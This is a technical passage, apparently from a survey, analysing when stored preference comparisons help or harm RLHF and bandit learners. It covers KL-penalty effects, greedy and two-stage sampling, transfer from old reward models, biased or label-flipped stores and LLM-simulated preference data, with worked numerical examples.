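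The $10\,m$ fresh trajectories also satisfy the first condition, so the store only has to exceed a fixed minimum size that does not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The simulation argument does not rule out this gain, because here the choice of stored data reflects the optimal policy. A store with $C^*(\sigma)=2$ comes from a policy that already does most of what the optimal policy does. The learner uses the stored data to guide its exploration and can then collect as many similar trajectories as it needs.

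This is only partly encouraging for language models. Li and colleagues assume that the learner receives the full reward function after exploring, so it uses the fresh trajectories to learn the transitions. In text generation, the learner already knows the transitions but not the reward. A store of good answers can still help the learner decide where to look, but the $100\,m$ and $10\,m$ in the example don't translate into numbers of human comparisons.

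#### One term or two?

Huang and colleagues (2025), who analyze pooled data, describe the bounds of Li and others, and of Tan and others (2024) for linear problems, as having one term that shrinks with the total amount of data and another that shrinks only with the fresh data. This is close to the form that the 90-of-100 example requires. Huang and colleagues' own bound has a single term, in which $N$ stored trajectories count as $N/C_*$ fresh ones. $C_*$ is the squared uncertainty about the optimal policy's value divided by the squared uncertainty about the value of the policy that produced the stored data.

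They also prove that on some problem every hybrid learner has a simple regret of at least order $1/\sqrt{N/C_*+T}$. Their method matches this lower bound in its dependence on the amount of data and coverage. Since $N/C_*+T$ is at most twice the larger of its two terms, the single-term bound is at most a factor of $\sqrt2$ smaller than the bound for the better source alone.

The bound of Huang and colleagues appears to be looser than the two-term ones when the store misses part of what the optimal policy does, although they consider it tighter. In that case, more stored data cannot reduce the uncertainty about that policy below a fixed level, so $C_*$ grows in proportion to $N$ and $N/C_*$ stops growing. For large $T$, their bound then shows almost no benefit from the store, while the result of Li and colleagues reduces the fresh data needed by a factor of ten in the example above. The lower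 bound does not contradict this, because its hard problem is a two-armed bandit, which has no large covered part to set aside.

#### Which store suits which kind of regret?

The single-term analysis is more useful for distinguishing simple regret, which depends on coverage of the optimal policy, from cumulative regret, which depends on coverage of suboptimal policies. Huang and colleagues tested this distinction with three stored datasets of equal size, one from the optimal policy and two from increasingly poor policies. One test used 2,000 stored trials from a linear contextual bandit with 100 actions and ten features. The other used 1,000 stored trajectories from a problem with five states, ten actions and three steps. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

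In both tests, the store from the optimal policy gave the lowest simple regret and the store from the poorest policy gave the lowest cumulative regret. In the three-step problem, a learner with the optimal store even had slightly higher cumulative regret than one with no store, because its optimism led it to try actions that were rare in the store, and these were mostly bad.

The conflict is probably milder with comparisons than with scores. A stored comparison between the best answer and a rival helps both to identify the best answer and to rule out the rival, whereas a stored score for the best answer gives no information about its rivals. Stored comparisons between good answers and a wide range of close competitors could therefore help both the developer who pays annotators and the service that experiments on its users. If the stored comparisons cover only a few top answers, the service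 would still have to try all the others.

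## How does staying close to a reference model change the value of stored data?

The lower bounds for HPO's linear case set the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, to zero, so the best policy can be one that the reference policy almost never follows. Language model developers normally keep the penalty, which limits how much more often the best policy can give an answer than the reference does. Comparisons of the reference policy's own answers therefore always carry some information about the best policy, though how much depends heavily on $\beta$.

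### How far can the best policy move?

The earlier formula makes the best policy $\pi^*$ proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, with normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving it for the reward and substituting into the objective for one prompt gives, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

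The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, and the gap of any other policy is $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $e^{r/\beta}$ is at most $e^{R/\beta}$. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's answers, so it is at least 1. Hence

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\le e^{R/\beta}$$

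and a similar argument shows that the ratio is at least $e^{-R/\beta}$. With $R=1$, the upper limit is about 2.7 at $\beta=1$, 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and 490 million at $\beta=0.05$.

Suppose the best policy gives some answer half the time, and the store holds 50,000 pairs of answers drawn from the reference model. At $\beta=1$, the reference must give that answer at least 27% of the time, so it appears about 27,000 times or more among the 100,000 stored answers. At $\beta=0.1$, the reference may give it only once in 22,000 answers, and the store would then contain four or five copies. If another model wrote the stored answers, there is no minimum on how often the answer appears in the store.

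### Small errors cost little

The penalty also changes how errors in the estimated reward affect the final policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, show that a policy computed from an estimate $\hat r$ has a gap of at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]$$

where the average is over answers from a policy that lies between the learned one and the best one.

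For example, if two answers are equally likely under the reference, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$, the best policy gives the better answer 73.1% of the time. A learner that estimates the reward difference as 1.1 gives it 75.0% of the time and has a gap of 0.00095. Doubling the error to 0.2 raises the gap to 0.0037, nearly four times as large. Without the penalty, the learner would always give the answer with the higher estimate, so it would lose the whole reward difference if it ranked the answers wrongly and nothing otherwise.

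The squared error of an estimate from $n$ comparisons shrinks like $1/n$. Reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is 10,000 rather than a million, ignoring other factors. The faster rate helps only when $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\beta$. Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for $\beta$ below 1/4 and $\varepsilon$ below 1/256, every algorithm needs at least the smaller of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case, times the logarithm of the size of the reward class.

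The gap here is measured against the policy that is best when the penalty is included. In the example, that policy earns an average reward of 0.73 at $\beta=1$, while always giving the better answer would earn 1. A developer who raises $\beta$ makes the problem easier partly by accepting a target policy that earns less reward.

### Two-stage sampling

Zhao and colleagues use these facts in an algorithm that updates the sampling model only once:

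1. For $m$ prompts, it samples two answers from the reference policy and asks a rater to compare them.
2. It fits a reward function to these comparisons and computes the best policy for it, with the KL penalty. This is the intermediate policy.
3. For $n$ new prompts, it samples both answers from the intermediate policy and collects comparisons.
4. It refits the reward to all $m+n$ comparisons and returns the best policy for the new estimate.

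Up to constants, the algorithm reaches a gap of order $\varepsilon$ with

$$m\approx e^{R}\,\frac{D^2}{\beta^2}\,L\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\approx e^{R}\,\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\,L$$

where $L$ is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable reward functions divided by the permitted failure probability. The coefficient $D^2$ measures coverage. It compares the largest squared error that a wrong reward function can have on a single answer with that function's typical squared error on reference answers, ignoring errors that shift all answers to a prompt equally. With $d$ linear features, a well-spread reference policy brings $D^2$ down to the order of $d$. If answers share no features, an answer that the reference gives once in a million times pushes $D^2$ into the hundreds of thousands.

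Coverage affects only the first number, which does not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The first stage has to bring the error in every reward below $\beta$. After that, the intermediate policy gives every answer at least about $1/55$ as often as any policy that matters for the final gap, so pairs sampled from it are good enough for the rest of the learning. When Zhao and colleagues measure coverage by probability ratios within a KL ball, as Song and colleagues did, the coverage coefficient multiplies $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$. They leave open whether it can be made additive under that measure too.

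Getting the error below $\beta$ takes many more comparisons when $\beta$ is small. In the earlier example, answers A and C have rewards 2 and 0. Estimating the difference between their rewards to within 1 takes about 38 comparisons of A with C, and estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 3,800.

A developer's stored comparisons can replace the first stage if the current reference policy wrote both answers in each pair. The 2,000 fresh comparisons should then come from a model trained on the store, and raters can label them in a single batch. With $R=1$, $D^2=20$ and $L=100$, the first stage needs about 5,400 comparisons at $\beta=1$ and 540,000 at $\beta=0.1$, ignoring the theorem's constants. A store of 50,000 is therefore large enough at $\beta=1$ but not at $\beta=0.1$. Once the store is large enough, adding more comparisons to it does not improve the theorem's guarantee.

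Zhao and colleagues simulated this two-stage scheme with $m=n$ and compared it to drawing the same total number of pairs from the reference. The two-stage scheme had a much smaller gap over ten runs. The reference gave each of the five possible answers 20% of the time, so coverage was never a problem. The experiment shows the benefit of comparing answers that the learned policy favours, but it doesn't test whether the scheme can find good answers that the reference rarely gives.

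### Why greedy sampling can be enough

A greedy learner acts on its current best estimate, with no bonus for untried options. In an ordinary bandit, a few unlucky results can make the best arm look so bad that the learner never tries it again. The KL penalty prevents this because every policy the learner might compute keeps some probability on every answer the reference model can give.

In October 2025, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* turned this observation into a regret bound. In each round its algorithm samples one answer from the current policy and one from the reference, asks for a comparison, refits the reward and computes the new best policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the Bradley-Terry model, the cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is at most of order

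$$e^{1/\beta}\,d_E\,\log(N_{\mathcal R}T/\delta)$$

Here $N_{\mathcal R}$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the permitted failure probability. The eluder dimension $d_E$ measures how often a reward function that fits all the past comparisons can still be badly wrong about the next one, much like HPO's sequential exploration coefficient. (The original papers write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$.)

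The proof bounds the regret in each round by a squared error, as in the two-stage analysis, and then uses the limit on probability ratios. If the estimate is wrong about an answer that the best policy often gives, the error shows up in the comparisons because the reference also gives that answer at least occasionally. The resulting regret bound grows logarithmically with $T$, whereas the usual bounds without the penalty grow like $\sqrt T$.

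The same paper proves an offline version with no pessimism. It requires

$$\frac{6\,e^{2/\beta+1}}{\beta\,\varepsilon}\,C\,\log(N_{\mathcal R}/\delta)$$

stored comparisons, where $C$ measures how well the store covers pairs of answers from the reference policy. If the reference wrote the stored answers, $C$ is 1. A store from someone else's model needs more comparisons the more it neglects answers that the reference gives.

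Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension, which can be very large for flexible reward models. Their first theorem, from September 2026, is for numerical scores and bounds regret by the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta}\,\log T\,\log(N_{\mathcal R}T/\delta)$$

In this version the learner samples only from its own policy. Suppose A and B are equally likely under the reference, and the learner wrongly estimates that B has reward 1 and A has reward 0. At $\beta=1$ it still picks A 27% of the time and soon corrects the error, but at $\beta=0.1$ it picks A only about once in 22,000 rounds.

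More generally, each past policy gave every answer at least $e^{-2/\beta}$ times the probability that any policy the learner might now use would give it. The first $t$ rounds therefore cover the current policy, whatever the structure of the reward class, and reduce the reward estimate's mean squared error under that policy to the order of $e^{2/\beta}/t$. Summing this over the rounds gives the $\log T$. Wang and colleagues extend the result to comparisons, both under the Bradley-Terry model and when preferences can be circular. They also derive bounds for algorithms with an exploration bonus, which are worse than the greedy sampling bound when the penalty is strong but better as it weakens.

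### What the constants conceal

The factor $\frac1\beta e^{2/\beta}$ in the bound for scores is 7.4 at $\beta=1$ and about 4.9 billion at $\beta=0.1$. Regret here can't exceed 2 per round, or 4,000 over 2,000 rounds, so the theorem provides no information at that scale.

The offline bound for comparisons requires a lot of data even with a strong penalty. With $C=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a logarithm of 100, it requires about 120,000 stored comparisons at $\beta=1$ and 80 trillion at $\beta=0.1$. The simulations in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* use $\beta=1$ and six possible answers. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than methods with a bonus, but the curves had similar shapes. These simulations do not cover the range where the exponential factors become large.

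The paper leaves open whether the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is necessary. The earlier lower bound for online DPO, which is also greedy, suggests that some exponential factor is unavoidable in the worst case. An example uses the same two answers, $y_1$ with reward 0 and $y_2$ with reward 1, but a reference policy that gives $y_2$ with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$. A greedy learner that assumes $y_2$ has reward 0 keeps sampling from the reference policy until $y_2$ appears. At $\beta=0.1$, this takes about 11,000 rounds on average, and the learner loses 0.069 per round, or about 760 in total. At $\beta=0.05$, it takes about 240 million rounds.

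XPO's optimism term removes this wait. If the two answers shared features with others that the reference model often gives, the greedy learner could also infer the reward of $y_2$ without waiting for $y_2$ to appear.

### When only an old reward model survives

Sometimes only the reward model trained on the old comparisons is available, because the comparisons themselves are gone or belong to another company. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has $W$ such models of unknown quality and can collect fresh comparisons. (This is a different team from the two Huang groups in earlier sections.) Automatic text metrics can also serve as the reward models, and so can other language models, because any policy implies a reward function.

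Each source model has a corresponding policy, the one that is best for its rewards with the KL penalty. Sampling from that policy is useful if it often gives the answers that the true best policy would give. Huang and colleagues show that the policy's value limits how badly it can fail at this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]\le 1+\kappa_\beta\,\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

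The left side, which also averages over prompts, is the coverage coefficient when the data come from $\pi$. The constant $\kappa_\beta$, which is unrelated to the $\kappa$ for unequal comparisons, is of order $e^{2R/\beta}$. The bound holds because, by the identity at the start of this section, a policy with a small gap has a small divergence from $\pi^*$, and the limit on probability ratios then prevents a few rare answers from making the coefficient very large.

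Without the penalty, a small gap does not limit the coverage coefficient. If one arm has reward $R$ and another has $R-2\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$, always choosing the second loses little reward but provides no data about the first. With the penalty and $R=\beta=1$, a policy with a gap of 0.1 has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.9. At $\beta=0.1$, the same gap gives a limit of about 490 million, which the ratio limits already guarantee for any two candidate policies.

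#### Choosing a model to transfer from

The algorithm, Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), divides its rounds into blocks. It spends a fraction $\alpha$ of each block on an ordinary online method such as XPO. In each remaining round it does the following:

1. It fits a reward function to all the fresh comparisons so far.
2. It uses this to estimate how much each source policy improves on the reference, and adds a bonus that shrinks as it uses that policy more.
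3. It trains another candidate on the fresh comparisons with a pessimistic offline method, and computes a lower bound on that candidate's improvement.
4. It samples one answer from the candidate with the highest number and one from the reference, and asks for a comparison.

Optimism suits the source policies because they never change, so the learner can estimate their value by using them repeatedly. The candidate from step 3 does change, and it needs to replace the sources only once it is clearly better than they are. Huang and colleagues call this "self-transfer", because the learner reuses its own data as if someone else had collected them. Self-transfer also keeps bad source models from limiting the learner forever. At the end, TPO returns a policy trained offline on all its comparisons.

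If there are $W$ source models and $\Delta$ is the gap of the best source policy, the total regret is of order $W\sqrt T$ while $T$ is below $W^2/\Delta^2$, which is about 1,600 rounds for four source models and $\Delta=0.1$. For large enough $T$, the regret is of order $\sqrt T$, without the coverability factor in XPO's bound. This bound grows faster with $T$ than the logarithmic bounds for greedy sampling because its proof doesn't use the squared-error argument.

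The constants again make the theorem a poor guide for a budget of 2,000 comparisons. The corollary sets $\alpha=e^{-R/\beta}$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the online method gets one round in 22,000. The bonus in step 2 is $16e^{2R}\sqrt{\ell/N_w}$, where $N_w$ is the number of rounds with source $w$ and $\ell$ is a logarithm. With $R=1$ and $\ell=10$, the bonus is about 17 after 500 rounds with a source and takes about 14 million to fall to 0.1, although no true reward exceeds 1. Until the bonuses shrink, TPO as written mostly rotates among the source models.

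#### The practical version and its test

For language models, Huang and colleagues replace the value estimates with win rates. The learner samples from whichever source policy most often beats its current policy, or from its own policy if none does. A bandit algorithm with upper confidence bounds estimates the win rates. A low win rate is evidence of poor coverage, but a high one doesn't guarantee good coverage, so this rule is better at filtering out bad sources than at ranking good ones.

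Huang and colleagues fine-tuned T5-small (80 million parameters) to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset. The four sources were the text-similarity metrics ROUGE and BERTScore and two larger T5 models, with 250 and 770 million parameters. A reward model based on Llama 3 8B took the place of the human. They tried transfer with DPO, IPO and XPO as the underlying methods and report that it is effective on this task.

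The test shows that the selection rule can run with a real language model. It does not include a reward model trained on old human comparisons, so it doesn't show how much of the stored data's value such a model preserves when the data is lost. A reward model also contains no record of what its training data covered. If all the old comparisons were between A and B, the model still gives C a score, with no sign that the score is a guess. A developer who still has the comparisons should keep them.

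### Where should the next comparisons go?

The two-answer example shows roughly when sampling from the reference is enough. The rewards are still 0 and 1, but the good answer's probability under the reference is now whatever value is worst for the learner. The learner stays with the reference policy until it first samples the good answer, and that one sample reveals the answer's value. The table gives the expected gap that remains after sampling all pairs from the reference.

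| $\beta$ | Limit $e^{1/\beta}$ | 2,000 fresh pairs | 2,000 fresh and 50,000 stored pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.00007 | 0.000003 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | $3\times10^{43}$ | 0.86 | 0.83 |

These losses come only from missing one good answer, and real learners also make errors about answers they have seen. Still, the table shows that the value of data stored from the reference policy depends strongly on $\beta$. The 50,000 stored pairs provide most of the exploration at $\beta=0.1$ but barely help at $\beta=0.01$. For other reward ranges, the ratio $R/\beta$ determines the limit, so $\beta=0.1$ with rewards up to 2 is as hard as $\beta=0.05$ with rewards up to 1.

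When the penalty is strong, an exploration bonus adds little. Collecting more reference pairs is worthwhile only if the stored data does not yet determine rewards to within about $\beta$, for instance because another model wrote the stored answers and never produced one like C. Once the stored data determines rewards that closely, the developer should compare answers from the model trained on it.

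When the penalty for moving away from the reference model is weak, collecting more pairs from that model is a poor use of effort, since even 50,000 may miss the answers that matter. An exploration bonus works better if answers share features, because one comparison then resolves uncertainty about many of them. If a million unfamiliar answers have nothing in common, a learner using the bonus may have to try them one at a time.

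An old reward model can help most in this last case, because it suggests which unfamiliar answers to try. If it correctly gives $y_2$ a reward of 1 in the example with $\beta=0.1$, its policy produces $y_2$ half the time from the first round, and the greedy learner does not have to wait 11,000 rounds. Checking whether the old model is reliable enough to use this way takes fairly few comparisons. About 400 distinguish a 55% win rate over the current policy from an even split, which would leave the developer 1,600.

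## When does stored preference data make the learner worse?

Stored comparisons, and reward models trained on them, can harm a learner's performance as well as improve it. Most guarantees for hybrid learners assume that stored and fresh data come from the same source. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where a small difference between the sources makes a standard optimistic learner perform much worse than one with no stored data.

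The example has two arms and no noise. In live use, arm 1 always pays 0.5 and arm 2 always pays 0.55. The stored value is correct for arm 1 but is 0.45 for arm 2, an error of 0.1 that reverses the ranking.

Suppose the store holds 8,000 scores for each arm, and the learner follows the UCB rule with a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ in round $t$ for an arm with $n$ scores. Arm 1's upper bound never falls below 0.5, and arm 2's can't exceed 0.5 until its bonus reaches 0.05, at about round 22,000 ($\ln t=10$). Until then, the learner never pulls the better arm, so it loses 0.05 in every round, or about 1,100 in total. Without the store, the same learner loses about 150 over the same period.

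A larger store makes this worse. With 16,000 scores for each arm, the learner does not try the better arm for at least 485 million rounds. In general, if the stored error is $\Delta$ and the store holds on the order of $1/\Delta^3$ scores, the wait is on the order of $e^{1/\Delta}$ rounds. The learner could correct its estimate of arm 2 only by pulling that arm, but the low estimate keeps it from doing so.

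### Why a learner needs to know how wrong the store might be

Cheung and Lyu (2024) prove in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* that, without some other information about the mismatch, no learner can reliably detect it and discard the stored data while still benefiting from stored data that is accurate.

Their proof uses two problems with the same stored data. Suppose the stored scores average 0 for arm 1 and −0.1 for arm 2, with noise of standard deviation 1. In the first problem, the live rewards have the same averages. In the second, arm 2's live average is +0.1, so arm 2 is better. Over 100,000 rounds, a good learner that ignores the stored data earns roughly 230 less reward in either problem than it would by always choosing the better arm.

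A learner that relies on the store might pull arm 2 only 25 times when the store is accurate, and lose 2.5. But 25 scores determine an average only to within 0.2, which is as large as the difference between the two problems. When the store is wrong, the learner therefore has at least about a 30% chance of still pulling arm 1 in at least half the rounds, and its average loss in that problem is at least 1,500. It could avoid this only by testing arm 2 more often, which would cancel the reduction in loss when the store is accurate.

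In the general theorem, the gap between the arms is $T^{-\beta'}$ for some $\beta'$ between 0 and one half. Any learner that beats UCB's usual regret by a factor of $T^{\epsilon}$ when the store is accurate has regret of order $T^{1-\beta'}$ on some mismatched problem. This is more than the $\sqrt T$ that UCB guarantees, up to logarithms. Even an infinite store doesn't help, because it would be the same in the accurate and mismatched problems.

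Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, ARRoW-CB, needs no information about the mismatch. It trains policies with several different weights on the stored data and, in each round, uses the weight that would have done best on the fresh scores so far. It also picks a random arm in a small fraction of rounds, so it keeps learning about every arm. Because of this exploration, its regret bound grows like $T^{2/3}$ with the usual setting, so it does not contradict the theorem, which is about matching UCB. In tests on hundreds of datasets with varying degrees of mismatch, ARRoW-CB with eight candidate weights did better overall than learning from either source alone. It also did better than a version with only two weights.

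### Taking the smaller of two bounds

If the developer can limit the possible mismatch, safe use of the store becomes possible. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, takes as input a number $V_i$ for each arm that is at least as large as the difference between the arm's stored and live averages. For an arm with $m_i$ stored and $n_i$ fresh scores, it computes two upper bounds:

$$\bar x_i^{\text{fresh}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n_i}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar x_i^{\text{pooled}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n_i+m_i}}+\frac{m_i}{n_i+m_i}\,V_i$$

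Here $\ell$ is a logarithm that grows with the number of rounds. The last term allows for the largest error that the stored scores could cause in the pooled average. With high probability both bounds lie above the true mean, so the smaller one does too. MIN-UCB therefore uses the smaller bound for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest one.

In the two-arm example, suppose $V=0.1$ for both arms. The pooled bound for arm 2 then stays above 0.55, while the fresh bound for arm 1 falls towards 0.5 as the learner keeps pulling that arm. With the same bonus as before, the learner tries arm 2 after about 1,700 rounds.

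How much the store helps depends on the arm's gap $\Delta_i$ and on $\omega_i$, which is $V_i$ plus the arm's stored average minus its live average. Up to constants, the regret is at most

$$\sum_i\max\left\{\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}-m_i\,\Delta_i\Big(1-\frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i}\Big)_{+}^{2},\;\Delta_i\right\}$$

where the sum covers the inferior arms. Compared with the earlier bound for matching data, each stored score now counts as a fraction $(1-\omega_i/\Delta_i)^2$ of a full one. If $V=0.1$, the store is accurate and the gap is 0.5, the fraction is 64%. If the gap is only 0.1, stored scores count for nothing. Stored data save most regret on the arms just below the best, and these are the arms for which even a small possible mismatch removes the benefit.

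The direction of the error also matters. With a bias bound of $V=0.1$ and a gap of 0.5, stored data that underst ​ate an inferior arm's mean by 0.1 count in full, because the error helps the learner rule that arm out, while data that overstate it by 0.1 count for only 36%. Cheung and Lyu prove a nearly matching lower bound with the same fraction, so no algorithm that performs reasonably on every problem within the bias bound can do much better.

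In simulations with four arms, MIN-UCB used the stored data when $V$ was small and performed like ordinary UCB when $V$ was large. An algorithm that always used the pooled bound did much worse when $V$ was large. But all of this depends on a valid $V$, and the impossibility result rules out safely learning $V$ from the fresh data alone.

### Posterior sampling and direction-aware pooling

For posterior sampling, *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the median of three numbers for each arm: a draw based on the fresh scores, a draw based on the pooled scores and shifted upwards to allow for $V$, and the average of the fresh scores. The learner pulls the arm with the highest median. Taking the smaller of the two draws doesn't work because a random draw can fall on either side of the true mean, so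 the smaller one would often be too low for the best arm.

For example, suppose an arm's fresh average is 0.5 and its fresh draw is 0.7. If the pooled draw is 0.2, the median of the three is 0.5, so the suspiciously low pooled draw has little effect. If the pooled draw is 0.55, the median is 0.55, which is usually more accurate than the fresh draw.

In the regret bound of Li and colleagues, stored scores for an inferior arm stop helping once $\omega_i$ reaches a third of the gap, a stricter threshold than MIN-UCB's. But stored scores for the best arm also lower this bound, while they don't lower UCB's. The method therefore suits data from a competent earlier system, which will have chosen the best arm often. In simulations, it had lower regret than the UCB-based algorithms in every setting tested, especially when there were many stored scores for the best arm.

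When arms share features, a single number describes the mismatch poorly. In *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that knows the stored weights exactly and knows that the live weights lie within a distance $\rho$ of them. They prove that its worst-case regret is still of order $\min\{\rho T,\sqrt{dT}\}$. With $d=20$ features, $T=10{,}000$ rounds and $\rho=0.05$, the two terms are 500 and 447. Ignoring constants, even this small possible mismatch can therefore leave the learner no better off than it would be without stored data.

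Their remedy is to limit the mismatch separately in each direction. Suppose the answers again differ in whether they use plain language and whether they include an example. The developer might believe that new users value examples almost as the old raters did, to within 0.05, but might feel quite differently about plain language, by as much as 1. A single distance bound would have to be about 1, which would make the store nearly useless for both weights. Han and colleagues instead use a matrix $M$ and require that the difference between the live and stored weights, $\theta_{\text{live}}-\theta_{\text{store}}$, satisfy

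$$\|\theta_{\text{live}}-\theta_{\text{store}}\|_{M}\le\rho$$

If $\rho=1$ and $M$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 400, this allows the weight on plain language to differ by up to 1 and the weight on examples by up to 0.05.

Their algorithm then follows MIN-UCB in taking the smaller of two upper bounds, one computed from fresh data alone and one from stored and fresh data together. Its regret is never worse than the usual $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithmic factors. If there is no mismatch and the stored data leaves only $r$ directions poorly determined, the regret falls to about $\sqrt{rT}$. Another version, for developers who can't supply $M$, estimates the limits from stored and fresh data as it learns and has its own regret guarantee. But by Cheung and Lyu's theorem, such estimates cannot ensure on every problem that the learner both gains from the stored data when it is useful and avoids harm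 when it is not.

### Randomly flipped labels

All the results so far in this section assume numerical scores. The reasoning behind the impossibility theorem also applies to comparisons, because it depends only on how little fresh data the learner collects about an option it rates low, but the algorithms carry over less directly. Li and colleagues list *Learning Across the Gap* among the works that take the smaller of two bounds, but one of that paper's data sources always consists of scores.

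For comparisons, the simplest kind of error is a label that someone records the wrong way round. Suppose raters prefer the first answer with probability $q$, and an error flips each label independently with probability $p$. The store then records a preference for the first answer with probability

$$\tilde q=(1-p)\,q+p\,(1-q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde q-\tfrac12=(1-2p)\big(q-\tfrac12\big)$$

Flipping each label with probability $p$ multiplies every margin over 50% by $1-2p$. The majority preference in each pair stays correct until $p$ reaches 0.5, and reverses above that. But the number of comparisons needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse square of that margin, so the information in each label falls roughly as $(1-2p)^2$.

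| Labels flipped | Recorded rate for a 73% preference | Information per label | Clean labels that carry as much as 50,000 stored ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 100% | 50,000 |
| 10% | 68.5% | 64% | 32,000 |
| 20% | 63.9% | 36% | 18,000 |
| 30% | 59.2% | 16% | 8,000 |
| 40% | 54.6% | 4% | 2,000 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0% | 0 |

When 40% of the labels are flipped, the developer's whole store carries no more information than the 2,000 fresh comparisons. The information figures are for pairs with nearly equal rewards, and pairs with unequal rewards lose more. At a reward difference of 4, the lower-reward option wins so rarely that even a small share of flipped labels outnumbers its genuine wins, and flipping 10% of the labels leaves only about 11% of the information.

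Stored comparisons can hurt a learner that fits the Bradley-Terry model without allowing for flips, even when $p$ is well below 0.5. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with rewards 1 and 0, the best policy at $\beta=1$ gives the better answer 73.1% of the time. If the learner pools 50,000 stored comparisons of this pair, 20% of them flipped, with 2,000 clean ones, it underestimates the reward difference and gives the better answer only 64.2% of the time. The resulting gap is about 0.019, compared with an expected gap of about 0.00025 from the 2,000 clean comparisons alone. Adding the stored data therefore makes the gap roughly 75 times larger, even though that data ranks the two answers correctly.

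Flipped labels can also reverse a ranking that the learner infers from a chain of comparisons. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have rewards 4, 0, 3 and 1.5, and the stored data compares only A with B, C with D, and D with B. With 20% of labels flipped, the fitted difference between A and B shrinks from 4 to 1.3. The differences between C and D and between D and B shrink less, from 1.5 to 0.8 each, so C appears to be 1.6 better than B and therefore better than A.

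Both errors disappear if the learner replaces $\sigma(\cdot)$ in its likelihood with $p+(1-2p)\,\sigma(\cdot)$, but this requires a value for $p$. A developer could estimate $p$ by asking two new raters to label a sample of the stored pairs. If the new raters share the same preferences and label independently, their rate of agreement with the stored labels exceeds 50% by $(1-2p)$ times as much as their rate of agreement with each other does. For example, if they agree with each other 70% of the time and with the stored labels 62% of the time, then $1-2p=0.12/0.20=0.6$ and $p=0.2$. With 500 pairs, which would use half the fresh budget, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.06.

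### Stores that a language model wrote

Some developers now ask a language model to play the part of users and fill a store with its choices. Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Jump Start or False Start?*, tested how far such a store can be wrong before it does harm. They used three surveys in which American adults had chosen between described options:

- 1,970 people compared hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines that differed in seven attributes, such as efficacy and country of origin.
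- 1,714 people chose between hypothetical immigrants who differed in nine attributes, such as profession and English ability.
- About 2,100 people chose between holiday destinations that differed in six attributes, such as travel time and summer temperature.

A language model first generated up to 10,000 such choices for simulated respondents. Bayley and colleagues fitted LinUCB, a standard optimistic method for linear rewards, to these choices and then ran it on the real survey answers. In each round, the learner picked one of two options and scored 1 if the respondent had picked the same one. With only two options, the learner can infer the respondent's preference from this score, so the fresh feedback is equivalent to a comparison.

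They corrupted the store in two ways: flipping a share of the labels, or replacing a share with random choices. The table shows results for GPT-4o's choices on the vaccine survey with flipped labels. Each number is the reduction in cumulative regret relative to a learner with no store, so a negative number means the store increased regret.

| Labels flipped | 1,000 stored choices | 10,000 stored choices |
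|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| 50% | −3.9% | −7.8% |
| 70% | −7.9% | −32.4% |

Stored comparisons still help when 30% of their labels are flipped, but most of the benefit is gone at 40%, and they do harm at 50% and above. At 50% the labels contain no information, yet 10,000 of them do twice as much harm as 1,000. LinUCB treats them as real evidence, so the larger store narrows its confidence bounds around a meaningless estimate, and it needs more fresh data to correct this.

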